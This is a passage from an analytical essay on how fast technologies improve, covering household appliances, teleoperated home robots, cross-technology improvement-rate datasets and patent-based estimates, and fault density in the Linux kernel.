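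Kurzweil makes one argument about reliability, citing software that lands aeroplanes and monitors patients in intensive care. He wrote on Edge that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, and that nobody could say the same of human pilots. This refutes Lanier's statement that it is essentially impossible to get computers to perform complex tasks reliably, if Lanier meant it without exceptions. But Kurzweil gives neither the number of landings nor the cost of making the software so dependable. He also picks programs that do one well-defined job under heavy supervision. Lanier was mostly complaining about general-purpose computers, on which people install whatever they like, and office software could well keep crashing even if landing systems are excellent.

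Kurzweil also expected self-organising methods to make software less brittle. In *One Half an Argument* he points out that his own field, pattern recognition, relies on neural networks and other such methods, in which programmers do not spell out every logical step. He argues that these systems can become more complex without becoming as fragile as ordinary programs. He has a point, since a speech recogniser keeps running when a speaker mumbles. But it prints the wrong word, and a user who doesn't notice may be worse off than one whose program has visibly stopped.

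## What measurements show about household goods

Household appliances have become much cheaper to buy and run since the 1970s, but they do almost the same jobs. Krugman's kitchen test reflects the unchanged jobs but not the falling costs. The apparent size of the improvement depends on the measure, and some popular figures are less reliable than they seem.

Yearly rates make the measures comparable. For an input, such as electricity or hours of work, the improvement rate is the yearly rise in how much each unit produces. A refrigerator that needs half as much electricity as its predecessor from twenty years earlier has improved by 3.5% a year.

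### Ownership

The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century’s most disruptive technologies* summarises ownership figures that the economists Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu assembled in 2005 from various consumer surveys. About 40% of American homes had a washing machine in 1920, and 75% had one in 1990. Refrigerators spread much faster, from few homes in the 1920s to more than two-thirds twenty years later. Dryers, dishwashers and freezers began to spread only in the 1960s and 1970s.

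An ownership share cannot keep growing at a fixed percentage rate, because it cannot exceed 100%. It tends to follow an S-curve instead. On the simplest S-curve, the odds of ownership (owners divided by non-owners) rise by a constant percentage each year. For washing machines, the odds rose from 0.67 to 3 in seventy years, or 2.2% a year.

Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) gives the time four products took to go from about 10% to 90% of American households. The car took 74 years, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds that a household has the product by 81, so these times correspond to average growth in the odds of 6%, 7%, 8% and 26% a year.

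This apparent acceleration is based on only four products, and a different selection might not show it. Colour television also had an easier start than the washing machine, because most of its buyers already had electricity and a black-and-white set. Early washing machines could spread only as homes got plumbing and wiring, and in 1890 only a quarter of American houses had running water. The underlying numbers are also rough. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026) adapts them from various sources, which may have defined ownership differently.

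Ownership figures also don't distinguish between a 1920 washing machine with a hand-fed wringer and an automatic from 1990. The figures can show when a type of machine reached people, but not whether it improved.

### Electricity

The US government table *Refrigerator-Freezer Sizes and Energy Factors* (Buildings Energy Data Book, 2012) gives the average yearly energy consumption of new refrigerators, weighted by the number shipped. The average fell from 1,726 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 1972 to 462 in 2010, an improvement of 3.5% a year. Refrigerators also grew by almost a quarter over that time, so the improvement per unit of volume was 4.1% a year.

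Whether this improvement sped up depends on the year used to divide the series. Dividing it at 2000 makes the rate rise from 2.7% a year in the 1990s to 4.3% in the following decade, while dividing it at 2001 makes the rate fall from 4.5% to 2.3%. The results differ because average consumption dropped by a fifth between those two years, when a stricter federal standard took effect, and the dividing year determines which period includes that drop. The record supports steady improvement in steps, but not acceleration.

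The drop came more from the spread of existing designs than from new inventions. In 2000 the most efficient model on sale already used 523 kWh, and the average new refrigerator reached that level two years later. Smarter House's *Food Storage* credits the long decline to thicker insulation, tighter door seals, larger coils and better compressors and motors, none of which changes what a refrigerator does.

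The starting date matters even more than the size of the cut in refrigerators' electricity use. According to Green Building Advisor, the average refrigerator's consumption rose from under 400 kWh a year in 1947 to over 1,800 in 1974, or by more than 5% a year. A comparison that begins in the early 1970s therefore begins near the peak. The average refrigerator of 2010 still used more electricity than that of 1947, although it was much larger and usually defrosted itself, so comparing the two understates the improvement in efficiency. Still, part of the progress since the 1970s reversed earlier waste.

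Canadian figures show a similar decline until 2016. Natural Resources Canada's *Energy Consumption of Refrigerators* shows the average falling from 639 kWh in 2000 to 396 in 2016, or 3.0% a year. The average jumped to 478 in 2017, when a new test procedure came in, and was 482 in 2020. The department reports a 25% fall between 2000 and 2020, but cautions that figures from before and after the change are difficult to compare. Canadians were also buying larger refrigerators, which offset some of the savings. Models of 24.5 cubic feet or more went from 2.5% of shipments to 17.2%.

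### Price in hours of work

Dividing an appliance's price by an hourly wage gives the number of hours a person must work to buy it. W. Michael Cox, then chief economist of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Good Ol’ Days, Maybe, but Not Too Cheap* that this is by far the best measure of living standards, because what matters is what an average American can afford.

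Human Progress, a campaigning organisation that publicises good news about living standards, compared how long an unskilled worker had to work in 1980 and 2020 to buy a coffee maker, toaster, blender, can opener, mixer and food processor. In the 1980 Sears catalogue the six cost $219.94, or 54.17 hours of work at the unskilled wage of $4.06 an hour. Similar items on Walmart's website in 2020 cost $93.87, or 6.54 hours at $14.36 an hour. The amount an hour's work could buy grew by an average of 5.4% a year, doubling about every 13 years.

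Overall American consumer prices roughly tripled over those forty years, so the unskilled wage gained only a little buying power. Most of the improvement must therefore come from appliances becoming cheaper relative to other goods. Better technology is one possible cause, but cheaper foreign labour and discount retailing probably explain a good part of it, and comparing prices cannot show how much each contributed.

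Rates of improvement also varied widely around the average. Food processors, still fairly new in 1980, improved by 7.9% a year and blenders by 3.2%. The blender's gain almost exactly matches wage growth, so its dollar price must have been about the same in both years.

Large appliances seem to have improved more slowly. Buying a refrigerator took 112 hours of work in 1970 and 68 in 1997, an improvement of 1.9% a year, according to Scott Burns' newspaper column *No Rain On This Parade*, which draws on Alm and Cox's *Time well spent* (1997).

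Human Progress gets a much higher figure for refrigerators, 5.6% a year since 1927, but it compares a household refrigerator with a mini fridge. An entry-level worker had to work 2,100 hours to buy General Electric's first household refrigerator in 1927, and 9.8 hours to buy the modern Walmart mini fridge. A mini fridge cannot replace a full-sized refrigerator for a family that needs one.

### Quality adjustment and service life

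The mini fridge is an extreme case of a problem that statistical offices face whenever they measure inflation. Price collectors try to follow the same model in the same shop from month to month. When the shop stops selling it, they have to choose a replacement, and the office must decide how much of the price difference reflects a difference in quality.

The price change that a statistical office records depends on how it adjusts for quality. Suppose an $800 refrigerator is replaced by a $900 one with an ice maker. If the office ignores quality, it records a 12.5% rise. If it assumes the extra $100 pays entirely for quality, it records no change. If it values the ice maker at $150, it compares $750 with $800 and records a 6.3% fall.

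To value such features, statisticians often use hedonic regression. They collect the prices and features of many models on sale at one time and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b₁ · volume + b₂ · ice maker + …

Each b estimates the proportion that a feature adds to the price when the other features stay the same. This works only if models differ in that feature. When a regulation forces every manufacturer to adopt the same improvement, there are no models without it for comparison, so the office must estimate its value another way, for example from the electricity saved.

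Electricity use matters a lot for refrigerators. A leaflet by the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules, puts the running cost of a typical refrigerator at about $60 a year, compared with over $200 for one from the 1970s. Saving $140 a year adds up to $1,400 over ten years, which is more than the $800 to $1,000 that The New Atlantis' *Are We Worthy of Our Kitchens?* gives as the price of an ordinary Whirlpool refrigerator. An index that leaves out running costs therefore excludes most of what the buyer gained.

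Adjusting for quality can also lower the rate of improvement. Human Progress did not make this adjustment, and many people suspect that old appliances lasted longer. If the six small appliances of 2020 last half as long as those of 1980, their shorter life doubles the cost of each year of use and lowers the improvement rate by a third, from 5.4% to 3.6%.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration asks households how old their main refrigerator is. Among households with incomes above $90,000, 20% had one less than two years old in 2005, and 15% did in 2009. If people replaced refrigerators at a steady pace, these shares would mean that they kept each one for 10 years in 2005 and about 13 in 2009. Service life would then have improved by 7% a year, which is hard to believe. A deep recession began between the surveys, and people were probably putting off purchases. Good evidence on service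 life would require tracking machines from purchase to scrapping over several decades.

A high price does not guarantee durability either. The New Atlantis cites *Consumer Reports* data in which 28% of refrigerators from the luxury brand Sub-Zero had needed repairs, compared with 7% of Whirlpool's. But differences between brands cannot show whether refrigerators as a whole have become more or less durable.

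### Hours of housework

Hours of housework come closer to measuring what people want from appliances. According to the World Economic Forum article, weekly time spent on meals, laundry and cleaning fell from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1970. That would be an average improvement of 1.7% a year.

Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* reports, by contrast, that American housewives worked about as many hours in 1960, 1970 and 1980 as their mothers and grandmothers had between 1910 and 1930. Total hours of housework could still have fallen greatly, because middle-class families once employed servants and by the 1920s far fewer did, so a housewife with machines took over other people's work. The historian Ruth Cowan, quoted in The New Atlantis, writes that a housewife of the 1950s produced alone what her counterpart in 1850 had needed a staff of three or four to produce. Counting the earlier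 housewife herself, output per worker rose four- or fivefold in a century, or about 1.5% a year.

Standards for housework also rose. In 1929 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd reported that some housewives found the physical labour lighter but spent the time they saved meeting higher expectations. A count of hours leaves out the benefit of those higher standards.

Since 2003, interviewers for a consistent US survey have asked people aged 15 and over to account for the previous day, activity by activity. Household activities took an average of 1.83 hours a day in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004), and 1.99 hours in 2025, according to its *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*. This was an increase of 0.4% a year. Time spent on food preparation and cleanup rose from 0.53 to 0.71 hours, mostly because men's time doubled, from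 0.25 to 0.51.

Time spent on chores can rise even if ovens don't get worse. People over 65 spend about 2.7 hours a day on household activities and teenagers spend 43 minutes, so the average rises as the population ages. Some people also cook because they like it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is also missing about six weeks of interviews from 2025 because of a government shutdown. But these numbers show no sign that better appliances have been freeing Americans from chores over the past two decades.

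### Why costs fall while the jobs stay the same

Put side by side, the rates are modest and uneven:

| Measure | Period | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of owning a washing machine | 1920–1990 | 2.2% | World Economic Forum |
| Refrigeration per kWh | 1972–2010 | 3.5% | Buildings Energy Data Book |
| Six small appliances per hour of work | 1980–2020 | 5.4% | Human Progress |
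| Refrigerators per hour of work | 1970–1997 | 1.9% | Scott Burns |
| Housework, hours saved | 1900–1970 | 1.7%, disputed | World Economic Forum |
| Household activities, hours saved | 2003–2025 | −0.4% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The claim that household goods have stagnated is wrong about their cost but largely right about their function. The New Atlantis describes the machines in today's homes as early twentieth-century technologies with minor modifications and some added features. The table gives little support to the claim that everything is accelerating. Its rates are far below those of computing, and the refrigerator data, the only series here with enough points to check, do not show a rising rate.

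One reason refrigerators are improving more slowly is that one that already keeps food cold can hardly do that job better. Further cuts in electricity use also become less attractive, because the same percentage saves less energy. A 3.5% improvement saved about 58 kWh a year on the average 1972 model but only 16 kWh on the average 2010 model. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, the next American standards will cut consumption by 10 to 15% from 2029 or 2030. The current standards took effect in 2014, so the legal minimum for efficiency is now improving by roughly 1% a year or less.

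The obstacle to reducing housework further is the manual work around the machine rather than saturation, since most people would be glad to do less housework. Doing laundry by hand took women a full day or more each week. In 2025 an average woman and an average man together spent about 2.3 hours a week on laundry, much of it presumably sorting, loading, folding and putting away. A washing machine that finished in half the time would save almost none of this, because people do other things while it runs. The time-use survey records only a person's main activity, so time spent reading while the machine runs counts as reading.

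Handling clothes is thus a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and limits how much laundry as a whole can improve. So is loading and emptying a dishwasher. A 2004 study by Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, which The New Atlantis cites, went further and concluded that most domestic appliances "do not save women any time". That seems too strong for the original washing machine, but plausible for a newer model that replaces an older one.

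### Household robots in late 2026

A machine that could pick up a shirt and fold it would remove much of this leftover work. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years, but they do not tidy away things left on the floor. NEO, a humanoid robot from the American company 1X, is more ambitious. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

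In the company's videos, NEO takes a cup from someone's hand and carries it to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away, apparently without help. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, reports that in a journalist's test NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements. SlashGear reports that the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025, probably the same test, and did not see it complete any task on its own.

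These timings measure the robot's body and its operator, not how well its software does chores. They also come from one early session on the manufacturer's premises. Judging the robot's autonomy would require a count of attempts, successes and human interventions over several weeks in ordinary homes, and none of the press accounts includes one.

1X is open about its use of remote operators. Its NEO robot is supposed to work by itself when it can, and owners can book a session with a company employee in the United States for anything it has not learned. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone, and suggests that it probably can't handle a task lasting more than 30 seconds. Each remote session also supplies training data, which 1X hopes will reduce the need for later sessions. The Chinese manufacturer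 Unitree has likewise told customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new hands that can sense touch and control the force of their grip, but judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. On 25 October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset. NEO will not reach customers outside the United States until at least 2027.

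TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* reports that the programmer John Carmack has suggested calling household robots like Neo "remotely guided domestic services". The name fits for now. When an operator in California folds the laundry through the robot, the household saves time, but a person is still doing the work, and more slowly than the owner would.

The subscription might be worth its price if the robot did the work alone. Two average American adults together spend about 30 hours a month on indoor cleaning and laundry. If NEO did all of it, $499 a month would come to roughly $16 per hour saved, which some households would gladly pay. At two minutes per garment, the robot would take an hour to get through a load of thirty items, but that would hardly matter if nobody had to supervise it.

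## Improvement rates measured across many technologies

Researchers who have compared dozens or hundreds of technologies find that most improve slowly and a few, mainly in computing and communications, improve very fast. Refrigerators and small kitchen appliances, for example, improve by a few per cent a year, much more slowly than computer chips.

Most of these researchers report the exponent g from the formula for exponential growth instead of the yearly percentage. The difference matters for technologies that improve quickly, since a doubling every 18 months corresponds to a g of 46% but a yearly gain of 59%. The rates in this section are exponents unless otherwise noted.

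### Smil's rates

In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued that progress in electronics had given people unjustified hopes for everything else. By his figures, transistor counts grew by 46% a year, while American corn yields had risen by 2% a year since 1950. Steam turbogenerators, which turn heat into electricity, became 1.5% more efficient each year over the twentieth century. Between 1881 and 2014, indoor lamps gave 2.6% more light per watt each year, and between 1973 and 2014, new American cars went 2.5% further on a gallon each year.

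The 46% rate assumes a doubling time of 18 months and is probably too high. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis explain in Communications of the ACM that the 18-month figure came from Gordon Moore's colleague David House, who meant the speed of chips. Moore held to 24 months for the number of components, which works out at 35% a year. That is still more than ten times the rate for corn or cars.

Smil's figures for long-distance travel show speeds rising quickly and then nearly levelling off. An ocean liner of 1900 travelled at about 35 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 885 km/h, a rise of 5.6% a year. Airliners since then have become only a few per cent faster in total. The average from 1900 to 2014, about 2.9% a year, describes neither period. Long-distance travel is therefore a better example for a critic of general acceleration than corn, whose yields have kept rising.

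The choice of measure can change the result a lot, though. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, multiply an aircraft's speed by the number of passengers it carries and find an improvement of 12% a year from 1926 to 1975. Aircraft kept growing after they stopped getting faster. For lighting, their data show an improvement of 4.5% a year in the light a dollar buys from incandescent bulbs, and 36% a year in the light from a single LED lamp. Smil picked his examples to make a point, and they are mostly measures of efficiency, which tend to rise slowly.

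### Cost records for 66 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a larger collection, chosen mainly by what data were available. They began with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, because they wanted to forecast technologies that were improving.

Leaving out the 13 technologies was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but they belong in any count of lagging technologies. They include crude oil, refined sugar, nuclear electricity (whose cost rose) and the free-standing gas range, a kitchen cooker whose price fell by about 1% a year. The electric range, whose price fell by 2% a year, was kept.

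Among the remaining 53 series, the median cost fell by about 7% a year. Five fell by more than 30% a year: laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year. No series fell by between 12% and 36% a year, so the fast technologies in this collection form a separate group. However, the collection is weighted towards chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 series, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972.

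Farmer and Lafond also tested whether the rates stay constant. In their basic model the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is a fixed yearly drift, negative for an improving technology, and n is a random shock. The shocks last. After a bad year, cost falls at the old rate from a higher level. Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at many dates in the past, took the average of the last five yearly changes as μ, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts. The errors grew with time about as fast as a constant μ would lead one to expect, after an adjustment for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

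A technology that was accelerating strongly would keep outperforming forecasts of this kind, but moderate acceleration could easily go unnoticed. According to the fitted line, a technology that improves by 10% a year has yearly fluctuations of nearly 10 percentage points around that rate. The difference between its average rates in two successive decades therefore has a standard error of about 4 points, so a rise from 8% to 12%, a 50% increase in pace, could be mistaken for chance.

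The evidence for acceleration is better in computing. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies of computer data over long periods that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over fifty years or less. The studies' findings agree with Kurzweil's curve for calculations per dollar. Farmer and Lafond cite no similar findings for other technologies.

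### Estimating rates from patents

Long performance records are scarce, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) infers improvement rates from patents in five steps.

1. They sort American patents into 1,757 domains. A domain contains inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. To find them, they look for patents that fall into matching classes of both the American and the international classification systems.
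2. They give every patent a centrality score. A patent scores highly if many chains of citations run through it, linking earlier inventions to later ones.
3. They correct the scores for age and citation habits by comparing the real citation network with 1,000 randomised versions of it, and then rank each patent against others filed in the same year.
4. For each domain, they average the scores of the patents that its own patents cite. The result, c, lies between 0 and 1.
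5. They fit a regression to 30 technologies whose rates researchers had measured directly, and use it to convert c into an improvement rate for every domain.

The idea behind step 4 is that a technology improves fast if it draws on inventions that are central to technology as a whole. The published estimates for the 30 measured technologies lie close to the curve

g ≈ 0.008 · e^(6.2c)

so a rise of 0.1 in c nearly doubles the estimated rate. Milling machines, with c = 0.27, come out at 4% a year, and processor chips, with c = 0.65, at 44%.

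The mean estimated improvement rate across all domains is 19.2% a year. But more than 60% of domains fall below 12.5%, and 82.7% fall below 25%, so a minority of very fast domains pulls the mean up. The slowest domains include simple mechanisms and household articles, in line with the appliance records. The fastest are mostly software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports estimates ranging from 2% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216% for systems that exchange information through several channels.

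In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) validated the method by repeatedly drawing half of the 30 measured technologies at random, fitting the regression to those 15, and predicting the improvement rates of the other 15. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable of the many predictors they compared, and it accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

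That is impressive for a measure that contains no information about performance, but it leaves room for large errors in single cases:

| Technology | Measured rate per year | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |
| Processor chips | 36% | 44% |
| Optical communication | 65% | 38% |

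Nine of the 30 estimates are off by more than a factor of two, even though the final regression used these same 30 technologies. The six technologies with measured rates below 6% average 3.8% a year, while the estimates from their patents average 9.5%. Regressions commonly overestimate the lowest values like this. If this is also true of the other domains, the share of slow technologies is even larger than Singh and colleagues report.

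The method cannot identify a technology that has stopped improving. The curve above never reaches zero, and even a domain with c = 0 would get an estimate of 0.8% a year. The measured rates behind the curve have a similar bias, because Triulzi and Magee fitted them only to record-breaking performances. The study therefore could not have confirmed critics' claim that kitchens have not improved.

It could not have found acceleration either, since each domain gets a single rate.

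The estimates for software need the most caution. Anuraag Singh, who led the study, told MIT News that researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. The rates for the fastest domains, which are in software, are therefore extrapolations with little data to check them against. An exponent of 216% a year means growth by a factor of about 2.4 billion in a decade, and it is hard to say what quantity would have grown that much. Singh and his colleagues also have a commercial interest in the method, as they founded a company to develop it and applied for a patent on it. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024) extends the approach to branches of AI, on the grounds that no precise way exists to measure and compare the performance of AI methods. The lack of a precise measure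 is a good reason to want an estimate, but it also makes any estimate hard to test.

### Why the rates differ

Some measures of performance have a ceiling, such as the efficiency of a steam engine, which is the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into work. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, traces it from 0.6% in the early Newcomen engines to 14% in 1843. Improvement slowed after about 1850, limited by the materials available and by the second law of thermodynamics, which sets a maximum efficiency. Similarly, a solar panel that converts 15% of sunlight into electricity can never improve more than about sevenfold on that measure.

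Computation was far from any such limit, and chip designers could move towards it by making components smaller. To fit twice as many components on a chip, they shrink each one to 71% of its former length and width. Smaller transistors also switch faster, and for about thirty years each square millimetre gave off no more heat than before. Shrinking components therefore improved nearly everything about a chip at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore’s Law Doesn’t Apply to Clean Technologies* reports that, over fifty years and for devices of equal size, the computing power of a chip rose more than a billionfold while the output of a silicon solar panel roughly doubled. Making a solar panel smaller only reduces the sunlight it catches. Ovens and car seats can't shrink much either, because they have to fit food and people.

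Even chips ran into limits. According to Denning and Lewis, clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, or 32% a year. Since 2002 it has stayed at around 3.5 billion, because faster chips would overheat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. This helps only with work that can be divided up. If a program takes time a for steps that must happen in order and time b for steps that n processors can share, it takes

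T(n) = a + b/n

and a program whose ordered steps take up 10% of the time can never run more than ten times faster. Denning and Lewis add that this limit matters less when there is more data to process, because each processor can run the same program on its own share.

Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies also improve faster when their components interact little. Suppose a change has an even chance of improving each part it affects, and succeeds only if it improves all of them. A change that affects one part succeeds half the time, while a change that affects five succeeds once in 32 attempts. Designers can shrink a chip's billions of nearly identical components by the same method, but a car's engine, gearbox, body and brakes all constrain one another. Denning and Lewis point out that no one knows how to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon, though that would take only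 about six doublings of fuel economy.

When one part of a technology improves more slowly than the rest, it comes to dominate the total cost. For example, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs and separated the main equipment from other costs, such as installation and permits. They found that wind turbine costs have fallen by 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. The total therefore falls by 2% a year when turbines make up half of it, but by only 1% when they make up a quarter. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, even though the rate at which turbine costs fall has not changed.

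*Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen patents, leads to a similar forecast. It finds that knowledge is patented at different but apparently constant rates in hydrogen production, storage and distribution and in fuel cells. Distribution has the lowest rate, so its costs should make up a large part of the final price. This forecast is less secure than the one for wind because it infers costs from patents.

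Costs other than panels have not held back solar power so far. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that these costs have fallen by 12% a year, the same rate as the panels. This is strong evidence against the Council on Foreign Relations article, which argued that cheaper panels would make little difference because a rooftop installation cost more than four times as much as its panels. The figures are global averages, though, and may not hold for every roof.

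Rates may also differ because some products sell in fast-growing numbers. Wright's law says that cost falls as a power of cumulative production Q:

cost = k · Q^(−b)

Under Wright's law, if cumulative production Q grows at a rate r, cost falls at the rate b·r, where b is the law's exponent. A product then improves quickly while its market expands, and more slowly once most people who want it have it. This would help to explain why improvement in kitchen appliances slowed. The effect of production is hard to separate from progress over time, because production has usually grown exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts from time alone.

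The two laws predict different costs for solar power once its growth slows. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the trend over time continues, and $12 to $15 if Wright's law holds.

### Faster rates from newer technologies

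Technology could accelerate even if no single technology did, provided that new ones improved faster than old ones. Lienhard argued in 1979 that this had happened. He expressed each rate as the factor by which a technology improves in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life. Mechanical clocks doubled in accuracy every thirty years from the fourteenth century to the 1920s, or about 2.2% a year. The speed of land vehicles grew at nearly the same rate for two centuries, even after aircraft had become faster.

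Technologies that began after the 1830s often improved much faster. The speed of powered flight rose tenfold per generation, or 7.7% a year, and the altitude of liquid-fuelled rockets rose 22% a year. Lienhard concluded that rates of improvement had been nearly constant until the 1830s and had then risen sharply.

If Lienhard is right, this is the best evidence for general acceleration in any of these datasets. It would also support Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, which requires successors to improve faster than their predecessors did. But Lienhard followed clocks for almost six centuries and rockets for only 25 years, and a short period can easily be an unusual one. His table of clocks implies improvement of about 3.2% a year between 1580 and 1715, and 0.7% a year over the next 135 years. If the record had ended in 1715, clocks would appear to be a faster-improving technology. He also treats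 a radical redesign, such as the electric clock, as a new technology, which affects the result by leaving the jump out of the old technology's rate.

New technologies do not always improve quickly, either. The depth of drilled wells grew by only 3.1% a year from 1841 to 1972. Nuclear power and practical solar cells both date from the 1950s. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than 2,000 by 2013, while American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. A proper test of Lienhard's claim would compare many technologies at the same age, including those that failed.

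### Three averages of the same progress

A mixture of fast and slow technologies can appear to accelerate even if no new technologies arrive and each one improves at a constant rate. If two technologies both start at a performance of 1 and improve by 2% and 40% a year, compounded annually, they stand at 1.22 and 28.9 after ten years, and at 1.49 and 837 after twenty.

A single figure for "technology in general" requires an average, and there are several kinds. The arithmetic mean of a and b is (a + b)/2, the geometric mean is √(ab), and the harmonic mean is 2/(1/a + 1/b).

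| Average | Growth in the first decade | Growth in the second decade | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15-fold | 28-fold | acceleration |
| Geometric | 5.9-fold | 5.9-fold | steady progress |
| Harmonic | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold | slowdown |

In the first year the three averages grow at similar rates: 21% for the arithmetic mean, 19.5% for the geometric and 18% for the harmonic. They diverge as the gap between the two technologies widens. The fast technology soon makes up nearly all of the arithmetic mean, so that mean's growth rises towards 40% a year. The slow technology increasingly determines the harmonic mean, whose growth falls towards 2%. The geometric mean always gives the two percentage rates equal weight, so it grows at a constant rate whenever both technologies do.

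If two machines do the same work and people can use either, total output follows the arithmetic mean. If a job has two steps that each took an hour at the start, and each technology speeds up one of them, the job's total time follows the harmonic mean. After twenty years the fast step takes about four seconds and the slow one forty minutes, so speeding up the fast step further saves almost no time. The cost of wind power behaves like the two-step job. The right average for a whole economy depends on how easily people can replace goods that improve slowly with goods that improve quickly.

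The apparent acceleration also depends on the starting date. The two technologies might be measured in light per watt and transistors per chip, which have no common unit, so the choice of year in which to set both to 1 is arbitrary. If both are set to 1 in year ten instead, the arithmetic mean grows 15-fold in the second decade, as it did in the first. The jump from 15-fold to 28-fold occurred because the fast technology's earlier gains increased its weight in the mean. That extra weight may be justified if people shifted their spending or working time towards the fast technology, but performance data alone cannot show whether they did.

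## The field record of software reliability

Lanier and Kurzweil argued about software failures without counting them. Researchers have since counted faults in widely used programs, and in the best-documented case the number of faults per line of code fell by more than half in under eight years. That improvement was much slower than the improvement in computer hardware, and the program grew so much that its total number of faults rose slightly.

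### Four measures of reliability

A fault is a mistake in a program's code. A failure happens when someone runs the program and the mistake takes effect. Researchers can measure defect density, the number of faults per thousand lines of code, without running the program.

Users care more about the failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour of use. If λ stays constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is

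R(t) = e^(−λt)

which is software reliability as defined earlier. A program that fails once in 1,000 hours has a 99.2% chance of getting through an eight-hour day, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 hours.

The total number of failures depends on the failure rate and on the total hours of use across all copies of the software. The harm per failure is a separate factor, and can range from a lost paragraph to a crashed aeroplane.

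These measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case where programmers improve enough to halve defect density while the amount of code in use grows tenfold, the number of faults in use rises fivefold. Whether people also experience more failures depends on how often they run the faulty lines.

There are few long public records of failures per hour for ordinary software, because companies that collect crash reports publish little of what they learn. Most of the evidence therefore concerns faults, the measure furthest from what users notice.

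### Faults in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many servers and every Android phone, has an unusually good record because anyone can download its old versions. In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve automatic checkers over 21 versions spanning seven years. Each checker looks for violations of one rule, such as code that keeps using memory after releasing it. The checkers found 1,025 faults, which lasted an average of 1.8 years before someone fixed them.

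Palix, Thomas and colleagues rebuilt most of these checkers for *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) and applied them to every kernel version from December 2003 to July 2011. They checked 5,169 distinct warnings by hand and judged 3,146 to be real faults. The kernel grew by 160% over those years and the number of faults by 12.5%, so faults per line fell by 57%. This means the lines of code per fault rose by about 12% a year.

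Between 1994 and 2001, by contrast, the code had grown 17-fold and the faults 33-fold, so fault density had nearly doubled. Going from decline to 12% annual improvement would count as acceleration in the strict sense, but the two studies are hard to compare. The teams used different checkers, and on the one version both examined, the first counted 1,025 faults and the second 569. The later study also tracked the kinds of fault that the earlier one had just publicized, and developers by then had tools for finding them. Neither study covers slow performance or bad design.

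The improvement also did not speed up after 2003. Between then and a version released in January 2008, the number of faults fell by 18% while the code grew by more than half. The number of faults then rose by 37% by July 2011. These figures imply that the amount of code per fault grew by at least 16% a year until January 2008 and by at most 7% a year after that.

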